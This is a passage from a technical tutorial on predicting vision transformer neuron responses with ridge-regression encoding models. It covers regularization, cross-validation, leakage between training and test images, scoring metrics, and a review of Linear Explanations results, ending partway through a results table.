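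Standardizing gives rare labels very large values. A concept that appears in 5 of 10,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.022, so its presence has a value of about 45 after standardizing. A tiny weight, which adds almost nothing to the penalty, can then change the prediction a lot based on only five images. It is reasonable to drop such labels or leave them unscaled.

The second step, reducing the number of features, is optional. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the largest d². *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* describes ridge as the gradual version of this, because PCA followed by least squares multiplies each direction's weight by 1 or 0, while ridge multiplies it by a number in between. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) combine the two by keeping enough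 components to explain 99% of the variance and then running ridge on those.

The 1% of variance that PCA discards can matter. With 1,000 standardized features, it equals the variance of ten features. PCA discards the directions that vary least, whether or not they drive the unit, so a feature unrelated to all the others is among the first it discards. If a unit responds only to that feature, no choice of λ can make the unit predictable. Bavaresco and colleagues also describe running PCA before their cross-validation split. Strictly, the components should be computed from the fitting images alone, but the harm is probably small because PCA doesn't use the responses.

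Random projection multiplies X by a suitably scaled p × k matrix of random numbers. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so it can't leak information from the held-out images, and the method takes little compute even with millions of features. It roughly preserves the inner products between the images' feature vectors, which are the only information about the features that ridge uses. For two feature vectors of length 1 and k = 1,000, the typical error in the inner product is 0.03 or 0.04. The error is spread evenly across all directions, including the important ones, so random projection usually needs more dimensions than PCA for the same accuracy. After either method, each predictor is a mixture of the original features and no longer corresponds to any single one.

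Reducing the number of features is often unnecessary. When the number of features p is larger than the number of images n, the ridge solution can be written as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which gives the same predictions but requires inverting an n × n matrix instead of a p × p one. For 10,000 images, each described by 650,000 map pixels, that matrix is 10,000 × 10,000.

The third step is to choose λ. The researcher can't choose it by minimizing the error on the fitting images, because that error is always lowest at λ = 0. Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection* describes the standard procedure. The researcher splits the fitting images into parts, fits the model with every candidate λ on all parts but one, and measures the error on the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the researcher picks the λ with the lowest average error. The held-out images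 are not used in this step. The chosen λ suits images like the fitting images but may not suit other kinds.

If each part is a single image, one fit to all the images is enough to compute all n held-out errors. Hastie derives that the held-out error on image i is (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Rᵢᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the prediction from the full fit and Rᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. For example, an image with a residual of 0.4 in the full fit and Rᵢᵢ = 0.2 has a held-out error of 0.5.

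The candidates should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because d² varies over many orders of magnitude and the shrinkage of each direction depends on the ratio λ/d². *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* uses 20 values from 10² to 10⁸ for brain data. With standardized columns, the d² add up to n × p, which helps to place the grid. For 10,000 images and 1,000 features the total is 10⁷, so at λ = 10⁸ no direction keeps more than about 9% of its weight, and there is little point in going much higher. *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) proposes searching instead over the length of the weight vector as a fraction of its unpenalized length. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the range does not have to be guessed.

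Squared error is a better criterion than the correlation r for choosing the regularization strength λ, even if r is the score to be reported. With a single feature, λ only rescales the predictions, which doesn't affect r, so every λ gives the same r. With many features, r still changes too little to locate a good value. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, compared the two criteria in simulations of a brain dataset. For voxels with reliable responses, selecting by r often gave the lowest λ in the grid, which never happened when selecting by squared error.

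The fourth step is to check whether the chosen λ lies at an edge of the grid. Gallant Lab explains that a λ at the top edge means either that the grid is too short or that the features don't predict the response, in which case the best model has weights near zero. At the bottom edge, the error may still be falling or may have levelled off. To distinguish these cases, Leutenegger tries three smaller values, keeps the chosen λ if the error improves by less than one part in a thousand, and otherwise excludes the result. The bottom edge needs more attention for artificial units than for voxels. Brain responses are noisy and need strong penalties, while a unit that closely matches one of the features may need almost none, so a grid that starts at 10², copied from a brain study, may start too high.

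Finally, the researcher refits the model with the chosen λ on all the fitting images, including those used to choose it. Some software divides the squared error by the number of images before adding the penalty. This changes the effect of a given λ, so it isn't safe to copy a value between packages.

### Thousands of units from one factorization

The matrix M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ doesn't depend on y, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every unit with the same features and fitting images. If Y has one column per unit, all the weights come from one product, W = MY.

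Dupré la Tour and colleagues estimate that fitting t units separately takes about (p³ + p²n)t operations, while the shared version takes about p³ + p²n + pnt. With p = 1,000 features, n = 10,000 images and the t = 36,864 MLP units of ViT-Base, separate fits need about 400 trillion multiplications and the shared version needs about 380 billion, roughly a thousand times fewer. The SVD also speeds up the search over λ, and each unit can still have its own λ. Once U, D and V are known, a new λ changes only the factors dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ), so it requires no new matrix inversion. Trying 20 penalties with five-fold cross-validation on this example adds about 9 trillion multiplications, nearly all of them for computing predictions, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

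This advantage is easy to lose by accident, because a standard software wrapper fits one model per target and so repeats the factorization every time. Ahmadi, Bellec and Glatard (2024), in *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding*, timed such a wrapper on 1,000 samples and 2,000 voxels. It took about 1,000 seconds on eight machines, while the version that shares the factorization took about one second on one machine. For datasets too big for one machine, they split the voxels into one batch per machine, computed one set of factorizations per batch, and ran up to 33 times faster than a single thread.

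The lasso has no such shortcut because different units have different zero weights, so its computation time grows in proportion to the number of units. Banded ridge's computation time falls between the two. A single SVD can't be reused for all combinations of penalties, but the random search needs only one factorization per fold for each draw of family scales, and that factorization can be reused for all units and all overall penalties.

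### Responses that are mostly near zero

Many MLP units are close to zero on most images and large on a few. If a unit outputs 8 on ten images and 0 on the other 9,990, those ten account for 99.9% of its squared deviation from the mean. Both the fit and the choice of λ then depend almost entirely on them.

One remedy is to compress the responses before fitting, for instance with log(1 + y). GELU never goes below about −0.17, so the logarithm is always defined, and a response of 30 becomes 3.4. Dupré la Tour and colleagues apply the same function to network activations used as features. The shared factorization still works. But the model now predicts the logarithm, and a good score on that scale can hide large errors on the strongest responses, so the predictions should also be converted back and scored on the original scale.

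Another remedy is to fit ridge to the pre-activation, the number that goes into GELU, and then pass the prediction through GELU. The pre-activation is usually less skewed, and the nonlinearity is known exactly. Mean pooling requires a separate prediction for each patch. If the pre-activations at two patches are 4 and −4, GELU of their mean is 0, but the mean of the two outputs is 2. Maximum pooling avoids this problem when the largest pre-activation is positive, because the same patch then has the largest output. Uncertainty in the predictions also introduces bias. If the true pre-activation is normally distributed around a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0.28, while GELU of the prediction is 0.

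The third option is to put the nonlinearity inside the fitted model, as ŷ = g(w·φ(x) + b), and choose the weights that minimize the error in ŷ itself. Hastie describes the general form of such models and notes that the ridge penalty stabilizes them in the same way. If g rises from zero like GELU, the model can predict responses near zero for thousands of different images even when their weighted features add up to different numbers. However, there is no closed-form solution, so each unit's weights have to be fitted iteratively. This is feasible for a few dozen units of particular interest, but the logarithm or the pre-activation is more practical for a survey of all 36,864.

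## Splitting the images and scoring the predictions

The researcher must not use held-out images to fit the encoding model or to make any choice while building it. The best way to set these images aside depends mostly on how many labelled images the researcher has.

### One split or nested folds

The simplest protocol divides the images once into training, validation and test sets. The researcher fits the weights on the training set with each candidate setting, keeps the setting that best predicts the validation set, and scores the result once on the test set. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used this protocol on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Using 10,000 test images took little effort because an image-text model scored the concepts.

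A large test set makes the score precise. For roughly bell-shaped data, the standard error of a correlation r measured on n images is about (1 − r²)/√n. At r = 0.4, the standard error is about 0.008 with 10,000 test images and 0.08 with 100.

Responses are easy to collect, but labels may not be. Suppose people have labelled only 500 images. Setting aside 100 of them gives an imprecise score and leaves less data for the fit. Nested cross-validation produces a held-out prediction for all 500. The researcher divides the images into five outer folds of 100 and sets one fold aside. Cross-validation within the other 400 chooses λ and any other settings, and a model refitted on those 400 predicts the 100. The researcher repeats this for each fold. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the inner loop as selecting the model and the outer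 loop as estimating its accuracy. Bavaresco and colleagues, who had 906 images, used five outer folds and chose among 20 penalties by leave-one-out cross-validation within each training set.

Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the inner search needs one fit for every combination of outer fold, inner fold and candidate setting, so five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 penalties need 500 fits. With ridge regression and a shared factorization, these fits take little time. The score measures the performance of the fitting procedure rather than one set of weights, since each outer fold has its own weights and possibly its own λ. A final model fitted to all 500 images should perform slightly better than this score, because it has more data.

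Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that nested cross-validation may add little when the model is fully specified and there is a large, untouched test set. It also matters less for choosing between methods than for reporting a score. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it on 115 datasets with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same folds to choose the settings and to report the accuracy. When there were few settings to tune, the flat version generally picked an algorithm about as good as the nested version did, but its accuracy estimate was biased. A researcher could reasonably use flat cross-validation to choose between Gabor energies and human labels, but would then need a different method to estimate the published R².

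Pooling the held-out predictions from all folds and computing one R² is safer than averaging a separate R² from each fold. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) pool them this way for brain data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* The difference is largest for rarely active units. If a unit responds to 5 of 500 images, each fold of 100 has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. The unit's responses in such a fold barely vary, and because R² is calculated by dividing the error by that variation, it can be hugely negative.

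### Leaks

A leak is any route by which information about the test images gets into the fit. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveys 17 fields and finds reports of leaks and related errors that affected 329 papers. Four kinds of leak are particularly likely in work on ViT units.

The easiest leak to create comes from splitting patches at random. A researcher who predicts a unit patch by patch gets 196 rows from each 224-pixel image, and a random split of the rows puts patches from nearly every image in both the training and test sets. If differences between images account for 40% of the variance across patches, a model whose only predictor is the image's file number, with one column per image, can learn each image's average from the training patches and reach an R² of about 0.4 on the test patches. It would score about zero on new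 images. Keeping all the patches of an image in the same set removes the leak, and the score drops if the leak had inflated it.

Feghhi and colleagues show that random splits can give badly misleading results. In their main dataset, people read short passages in a scanner, and earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so most passages had sentences in both the training and test sets. Under that split, a predictor that encoded only each sentence's passage and its closeness to neighbouring sentences beat GPT2-XL, a large language model. GPT2-XL's middle layers did worst under the random split and best when whole passages were held out, and the layer scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for encoding models, also reports substantially higher scores with shuffled splits on two datasets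 of people listening to stories.

Shuffled splits don't always inflate scores by much. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which classifies optical recordings of the brain, replacing shuffled splits with contiguous ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.5 points. The inflation depends on how alike the related rows are and whether the predictors can identify them. Patches of one image are usually very alike, and attention makes their tokens even more alike.

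Near-duplicate photographs cause the same problem between images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) searched two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for pairs that were close in a network's feature space, then checked the pairs by eye. It found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a stricter standard for what counts as a new image and found that 8% of CIFAR-10 test images had a near-duplicate. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of those images right, but leaving them out lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

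For a split within ImageNet's validation set, like Oikarinen and Weng's, the average effect should be smaller still. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found 29 pairs of identical images there and 69 images in near-duplicate groups, which is about 0.25% of the set. Single concepts can fare much worse. Of the 50 validation images labelled "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. A random split would put that building on both sides, and a good test score for "planetarium" might only mean that the unit responds to this one building. (The identical pairs cause a different problem. The two copies always have different class labels, so a model built on class labels will usually make two different predictions for one response.)

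Duplicate images help some encoding models more than others. Ridge regression on thousands of unnamed features can nearly memorize a photograph and so predict the response to any copy accurately, while a model with three named features has too few parameters to do this. If the error is much lower on test images that have a close neighbour in the fitting set, duplicates are a likely cause, and each group of duplicates should go entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the test set.

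Preprocessing fitted on all the images is a leak too. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, counts normalizing the training and test features together as leakage. That leak is usually mild, as is the one from running PCA on all the images. Selecting the features that correlate best with the unit is worse because it uses the responses, and it can badly inflate the score when there are few images. Among 10,000 features of pure noise, the best one will correlate at nearly 0.4 with the responses to 100 images, but at only about 0.04 with the responses to 10,000. If the researcher selects that feature using all the images, the false correlation carries over into the test folds. To find such a leak, the researcher repeats every step on the fitting images alone and checks whether the score changes.

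The last leak comes from using test scores to choose a layer, a pooling rule or a set of units. Suppose the activations of each of 12 layers in another network predict a unit with a true r of 0.30, and the standard error is 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 12 will score about 0.35 on average. Bavaresco and colleagues report the correlation for whichever layer predicted each voxel best, which probably raises their scores a little and gives networks with more layers more chances of a high score. Similarly, if 36,864 units were all unpredictable, the highest-scoring one would still reach an r of around 0.13 on 1,000 test images. These inflated scores fall when the researcher tests on fresh images. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing on the validation set or in the inner folds.

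### Images that the network has already seen

The ViT may have been trained on an image that was held out from the regression. The unit computes the same function f whether or not the ViT was trained on the image, so testing a claim such as "these features predict the unit's response to photographs like these" only requires images held out from the regression.

However, a network may respond differently to photographs that it trained on. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100. The network then correctly classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-100 test images that had duplicates in ImageNet, compared with 87.5% of the rest. The duplicates may just have been easier images, but the gap is a good reason for caution. Measuring how well an encoding model predicts the unit on photographs new to the ViT requires test images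 that neither the regression nor the ViT has used. To support a claim that a unit has memorized particular training images, a study needs to compare images the ViT trained on with images it did not.

Using ImageNet's official validation set reduces overlap with the training images but doesn't rule it out. Kisel and colleagues report that 797 of ImageNet's validation images have exact copies in its training set, and 269 have near-duplicates there. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained some of their ViTs on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found near-duplicates of 5,536 ImageNet validation images in JFT-300M, or 11% of the validation set, although removing them barely changed the measured accuracy. Test images can also overlap with the training data of the network that supplies the features. If that data is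 secret, newly taken photographs are the safest choice.

### R², r and r²

With yᵢ as the response to held-out image i, ŷᵢ as the prediction and ȳ as the mean of the held-out responses,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and there is no lower limit because predictions can be arbitrarily bad. Feghhi and colleagues replace ȳ with the mean of the training responses, so a score of 0 means the model predicts no better than that mean. The two versions give almost the same score on a large test set from the same distribution as the training set, but they can differ a lot if the test images come from another distribution.

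The correlation score r measures how closely the predictions and responses follow a straight line with positive slope, whatever its steepness and height. Unlike R², it doesn't penalize predictions for having the wrong scale or offset. Suppose the responses y have mean 0 and variance 1, and a model predicts 2y + 1. The points lie exactly on a line, so r = 1 and r² = 1. The error is y + 1, whose average square is 1 + 1 = 2, so R² = 1 − 2 = −1. Always guessing the mean would score higher, with R² = 0.

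The general relation is

R² = r² − (s_ŷ/s_y − r)² − (m_ŷ − m_y)²/s_y²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions and of the responses on the test images. The first subtracted term is the penalty for predictions that vary too much or too little, and the second is the penalty for predictions that are too high or too low on average. In the example each penalty is 1. R² can therefore never exceed r², and a large gap between them means that the model is badly calibrated. An excessive λ can cause this, as can test images unlike the fitting images.

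R² is the better main score when the encoding model is meant to predict the response itself. Feghhi and colleagues prefer it because it can be read as a fraction of variance, which makes it easier to tell how much one set of features adds to another. The correlation suits predictors with no natural scale, such as a 0-to-1 score for "dog" that hasn't been fitted to the unit. Oikarinen and Weng use it to score written descriptions of units. A correlation can look more impressive than it is, since an r of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variance unexplained. Reporting r² alone is the worst option, because it hides the sign. A model that predicts low responses where the unit gives high ones can have an r of −0.5, but its r² of 0.25 would be the same as that of a model with an r of 0.5.

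### Units that are rarely active

A unit might respond with 10 on 1% of images and vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the rest. Its total variance is then almost exactly 1, and the variation among the other 99% of images contributes only 0.01. The table compares two models of this unit. One uses only a yes-or-no label that marks the active 1%. The other predicts the small variation perfectly but misses every strong response.

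| Model | R² on all images | Typical error on the active 1% | Typical error on the other 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Small variation only | 0.00 | 10 | 0 |

The label has an R² of 0.99 but doesn't explain why the unit gives 0.1 on one ordinary image and −0.1 on another. This may not matter if the small values have little effect on the rest of the network, but that needs checking. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to zero and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Those neurons are less sparse than the invented unit, but the result is a good reason not to dismiss the lower range.

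A unit can also respond to different things at different activation levels. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and explains each range separately. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

Some studies make the problem worse by testing only on samples that produce strong responses. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each explanation on five of the 20 samples that activate the neuron most. Such a test can make "animal" look like a perfect description of a unit that responds only to dogs, because it includes no images of other animals.

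In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring explanations have this problem. For units matched with a suitable concept, they removed half of the concept's positive image labels or added as many false ones as there were true ones, then checked whether the score fell. Pearson's correlation fell for over 99% of units in both tests. Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks instead of values, fell for only 64% and 49%. For a rarely active unit, Spearman's correlation depends mostly on the ordering of thousands of images that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept.

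Pearson's correlation also failed when computed on 25 of the most activating inputs plus 25 random ones. Suppose a label for the unit above marks the correct 1% of images and another 1% by mistake. Its correlation with the unit is 0.70 on all images. But more than three-quarters of the time, a sample of 25 random images contains none of the mistakes, and the label then looks perfect. The test images should therefore be a random sample, and a large one for rarely active units.

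Passing these tests is necessary for a good metric, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, but not sufficient. Pearson's correlation passes them, yet it would give the one-label model in the table a nearly perfect score. The best addition is a separate set of scores for each activation range. The researcher sets the boundaries using the fitting images, for instance at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and reports for each range the number of test images, the average response, the average prediction and the typical error.

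The error should be in the units of the response, because R² can be misleading when it is calculated over a narrow range of responses. Suppose the responses are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the error has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. R² is 0.88 for all the images but −11 for those with responses between 4 and 5. R² is lower for those images because their responses hardly vary, even though the model's errors are no larger.

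Sorting the images by prediction as well as by response helps expose false alarms. If a model predicts 10 wherever the label with the mistakes applies, the images with strong responses show no error, and the false alarms are hidden among the 99% of images with weak responses. Sorting by prediction shows that half of the images with a prediction of 10 have responses near 0.

### Baselines

An R² of 0.2 means little without something to compare it with. The training mean is the lowest bar and scores about zero by construction. (Its r is undefined, because a constant has no variance.)

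Shuffling the responses shows how well a model can score by chance. The researcher repeatedly reassigns the responses at random among the fitting images, refits the model and scores it on the real test responses. Bavaresco and colleagues did this 1,000 times per voxel, and saved time by reusing the penalty chosen with the unshuffled responses. They also corrected for the number of voxels. This correction matters even more for a whole ViT, where about 1,800 of 36,864 unpredictable units would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Even after correction, a unit can pass when the model predicts it poorly. With 10,000 test images, an r of 0.03 is three standard errors above zero but explains less than 0.1% of the variance.

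Shuffling the responses before the split, so that the test images also get false responses, can expose some of the leaks. If features were selected on all images, the score is positive even though there is nothing to predict. The shuffle also exposes the patch leak if it keeps each image's 196 responses together. It does not expose leaks from near-duplicate images, because it gives the two copies unrelated responses.

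Random features are another useful comparison. Columns of noise should score zero or slightly less on held-out images, so they mostly test the code. The activations of an untrained network are harder to beat because they carry crude information about the input. Feghhi and colleagues examined earlier reports that untrained language models predict brain responses surprisingly well. They found that sentence length and position in the passage predicted the responses better than any combination of features that included the untrained GPT2-XL. Similarly, if an untrained ViT's activations predict a unit well, the researcher should check whether average colour and contrast predict it just as well.

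An untrained network can also supply the response to be predicted, instead of the features. If "dog" and "grass" predict a unit about as well when the ViT has random weights as when it is trained, the score probably reflects how dogs and lawns differ in colour and texture from other things. A unit's number has no particular meaning before training, so it is better to compare the trained unit with many untrained ones from the same layer and several random starts than with the one that has the same number. An untrained unit may also be a fairly simple function of the pixels, so Gabor energies could describe the trained unit reasonably well and still predict the untrained one better.

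### Intervals and summaries over many units

A bootstrap gives an interval for one unit's score. The researcher keeps the fitted model fixed, draws images from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more such samples, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. The researcher must draw whole images, or whole groups of near-duplicates. Drawing patches separately would treat an image's 196 related patches as independent and make the interval far too narrow. To compare two encoding models, the researcher computes the difference between their scores on each sample, using the same images for both, since an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

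The bootstrap works poorly for rarely active units. If only one of 100 test images activates the unit, 37% of the draws leave that image out, and R² varies widely between draws. No resampling method can make up for the missing images, so the number of active test images belongs next to the score. The bootstrap interval also leaves out the variation from fitting the model to different images, and the spread across folds is not a substitute for measuring that variation. Baygin and colleagues point out that fold scores are correlated because the folds share training data. With five folds, any two training sets have three quarters of their images in common.

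A study of thousands of units should show the whole distribution of scores. If every unit in one layer has an R² of 0.3, while in another layer 49% of units have 0, 2% have 0.3 and 49% have 0.9, the two layers have the same median. A mean with an error bar doesn't solve this. Oikarinen and Weng report averages over all the neurons in a layer with ± figures of 0.005 or less, which presumably describe the uncertainty of the average and not the spread between neurons. A histogram is best, and the text should also give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the share of units that beat each baseline.

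The distribution of scores should include the negative ones. Feghhi and colleagues set them to zero before averaging, so that a few noisy voxels don't dominate the mean. But if every unit's true R² is zero and the estimates have a standard error of 0.05, this produces an average of 0.02. The median also keeps a few noisy units from dominating, without altering any scores. Averaging only over units that pass a significance test raises the result too. Bavaresco and colleagues did this, but at least 90% of their voxels passed, so it probably made little difference. If only half of a ViT's units passed, with a mean of 0.3, and the others scored zero, the mean over all units would be 0.15. Units that give the same response to every test image have an undefined R², and the researcher should report how many there are.

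## What held-out tests have found for vision transformer neurons

Oikarinen and Weng published the closest match to the procedure described so far. They built encoding models of ViT neurons, each using at most ten named features, and scored them on 10,000 held-out images. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.35 in one ViT and 0.22 in another. Later studies have checked such scores against human judgment and applied similar tests to units other than neurons.

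### Building a linear explanation

Oikarinen and Weng used their method, Linear Explanations, to describe one ResNet-50 neuron as 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44.

The concept scores come from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. CLIP learns to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch, so captions compete with each other. SigLIP judges every image-caption pair separately, which suits photographs that contain several things at once. If s is the similarity between an image and a concept's name, the score is

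σ(a·s + a·b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b to make the scores match ImageNet's class labels, plus broader labels such as "mammal", as closely as possible. A score of 0.7 should then mean a 70% chance that the concept is in the picture.

Their list of 8,438 candidate concepts combines ImageNet's class names, another dataset's labels and several thousand English nouns. They dropped any concept whose five highest scores averaged below 0.5, since the images probably didn't show it. The calibration and this filter both seem to have used all 50,000 images, including the test images. This is a leak in principle, but it probably had a negligible effect on the scores because neither step used the neurons' responses.

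The next step is to fit an elastic net to the 70% of images reserved for training, with 99% of the penalty mix on the lasso term. The elastic net alone did not reliably produce formulas as short as five concepts, so a greedy search follows. The search takes the ten concepts with the highest weights and tries adding each one to those already chosen, refitting the weights without a penalty and measuring the correlation on the validation images. It keeps the best addition and repeats until it has ten concepts or no addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02.

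The search starts from the concepts with the highest weights, not the largest absolute weights, so it will seldom try a concept that lowers the response. It also adds little accuracy. On ResNet-50, keeping the five highest-weighted concepts and refitting gave the same average score as the greedy search, 0.38. The advantage of the greedy search is shorter formulas for neurons that need fewer concepts.

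### Simulation with a second model

Simulation means predicting a unit's responses to new images from a written explanation of the unit. Oikarinen and Weng used a second, larger SigLIP model to score the concepts in the explanation on the 10,000 test images. They used the formula to turn those scores into predicted responses, then compared these with the real responses using Pearson's r.

Simulation is a harder test than an ordinary held-out score because the formula's words and weights have to predict the neuron's responses using a different model's score for each word. Suppose the first model gives a high "harmonica" score to anything with a row of small holes, and a neuron responds to rows of small holes. The formula will include "harmonica", and it will predict well as long as the same model supplies the scores. Its predictions will get worse when the scores come from a second model that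 identifies harmonicas correctly.

The two SigLIP models are closely related, though, and may share some mistakes. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model as the simulator instead, the average score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The average for a version of their explanations built from ImageNet's labels instead of SigLIP scores fell only from 0.29 to 0.25, roughly halving the SigLIP version's lead. CLIP is also a weaker simulator, which lowers every score, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from using a simulator less closely related to the model behind the explanations.

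### The scores

The table shows average correlations for MLP neurons in the last block of two ViTs, measured at the class token, and for units in the last stage of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng that picks one concept to match the images that most activate a neuron.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, from labels | Linear, from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
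| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For a single neuron with r = 0.35, r² is 0.12, so a well-scaled prediction accounts for about 12% of the variance in its responses. Squaring the mean r across neurons doesn't generally give the mean r². If half the neurons had r = 0.7 and half had r = 0, the mean r would also be 0.35, but the mean r² would be about 0.25.

Oikarinen and Weng report that ViT neurons tend to be either very hard to interpret or fairly specific to one thing. A few scored above 0.9, which none of the neurons they tested in convolutional networks did. Both kinds get short explanations, because the search stops early when one concept is enough or when no concept helps. Explanations averaged 1.8 concepts for ViT-B/16 and 4.7 for ResNet-50.

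About 5% of the neurons in the last block of ViT-B/16 were practically dead: their activations never exceeded 0.01 on any image. Leaving them out raises the average correlation only from 0.349 to 0.363, which implies that the dead neurons averaged about 0.1. Neurons with such small activations can still have a nonzero correlation because correlation ignores scale. In ViT-L/16, every neuron in the last block was dead, and deleting the whole block didn't change the network's accuracy, so the table has ViT-L/32 instead.

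The results also support choosing MLP neurons over coordinates of the residual stream. In the last block of ViT-B/16, residual coordinates averaged 0.15 and MLP neurons 0.35. One block earlier, the averages were much closer, at 0.26 and 0.31. Comparing the two blocks isn't safe, because Oikarinen and Weng used only the class token in the last block and averaged over all tokens in the one before.

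The paper reports no scores for earlier ViT blocks. In ResNet-50, the average score fell to 0.23 in the first stage. The simulator scores whole images and can't locate a concept within them, which probably lowers scores most in early layers.

### Putting the prediction back into the network

A correlation treats every error of the same size alike, whether or not it affects what the network does. Ablation scoring replaces a neuron's real response with the predicted one, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the loss L (a measure of how badly the network classifies an image) changes:

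score = 1 − Σ|L(predicted) − L(real)| / Σ|L(mean) − L(real)|

The sums run over the test images, and L(mean) is the loss when the neuron is fixed at its average response. A score of 1 means the prediction is a perfect substitute for the neuron's response, and 0 means it is no better than the average response. Oikarinen and Weng first tuned the scale and offset of the predictions on the validation images.

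They measured this on ResNet-50 only. Linear Explanations averaged 0.07 with SigLIP scores and 0.04 with labels, and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.02. A score of 0.07 is consistent with a correlation of 0.38, although it sounds much worse. A well-scaled prediction with correlation r has errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those of a constant prediction. If the change in loss is roughly proportional to the size of the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 0.07 for r = 0.38 and 0.04 for r = 0.29. This also fits their observation that the ablation score rises with the square of the correlation. By this estimate, a score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87, and ViT-B/16 would score about 0.06.

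CLIP-Dissect's low score fits the earlier finding that the most activating images account for little of a neuron's effect. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 images, which make up 0.2% of all the images and account for 1.5% of the effect. Another method, MILAN, uses the top 15, which account for only 0.26%. Each of the 100 images matters seven or eight times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

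### Checking the scores with human raters

Correlation is a well-supported choice of score, since Pearson's correlation passed the sanity checks run by Oikarinen and colleagues. They also put 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework. Each method compares a neuron's responses with the presence of a concept across a set of images, so the methods differ mainly in the metric and the choice of images.

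One popular metric that failed was AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher response than a random image without it. Suppose a unit gives 1 on the 100 dog pictures among 10,000 images and 0 on the rest. If half of the dog labels are missing, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, as it should. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.997, because just 50 of the 9,950 pictures without a dog label are wrongly labelled.

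In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge what is in each picture, whereas simulation relies on a model. Having three raters label all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 per explanation, so they showed raters only 90 images for each. They favoured images on which the neuron's response and a SigLIP score for the concept were both far from average, and gave less weight to images that were more likely to be picked so that the result still estimates the correlation over the whole set. This sampling method needed about 30 times fewer labels than picking images at random.

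The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in 1% of images, that error rate would produce about 15 false positives for every true positive. To correct for this, the study used Bayes' rule to combine two raters' answers with a prior probability. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers give only a 31% chance that the concept is present. The alternative was to use the SigLIP score as the prior, and with a score of 0.5, the same two answers give a 98% chance.

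The study covered 100 random neurons from the last MLP of ViT-B/16 and 100 from ResNet-50. It compared five methods, each limited to a single description per neuron. Two of them are described above. Of the other three, INVERT picks the class label with the best AUC, Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that activate the neuron most, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also run its own experiments on the neuron. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16.

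| Method | Simulation | Raters, 1% prior | Raters, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
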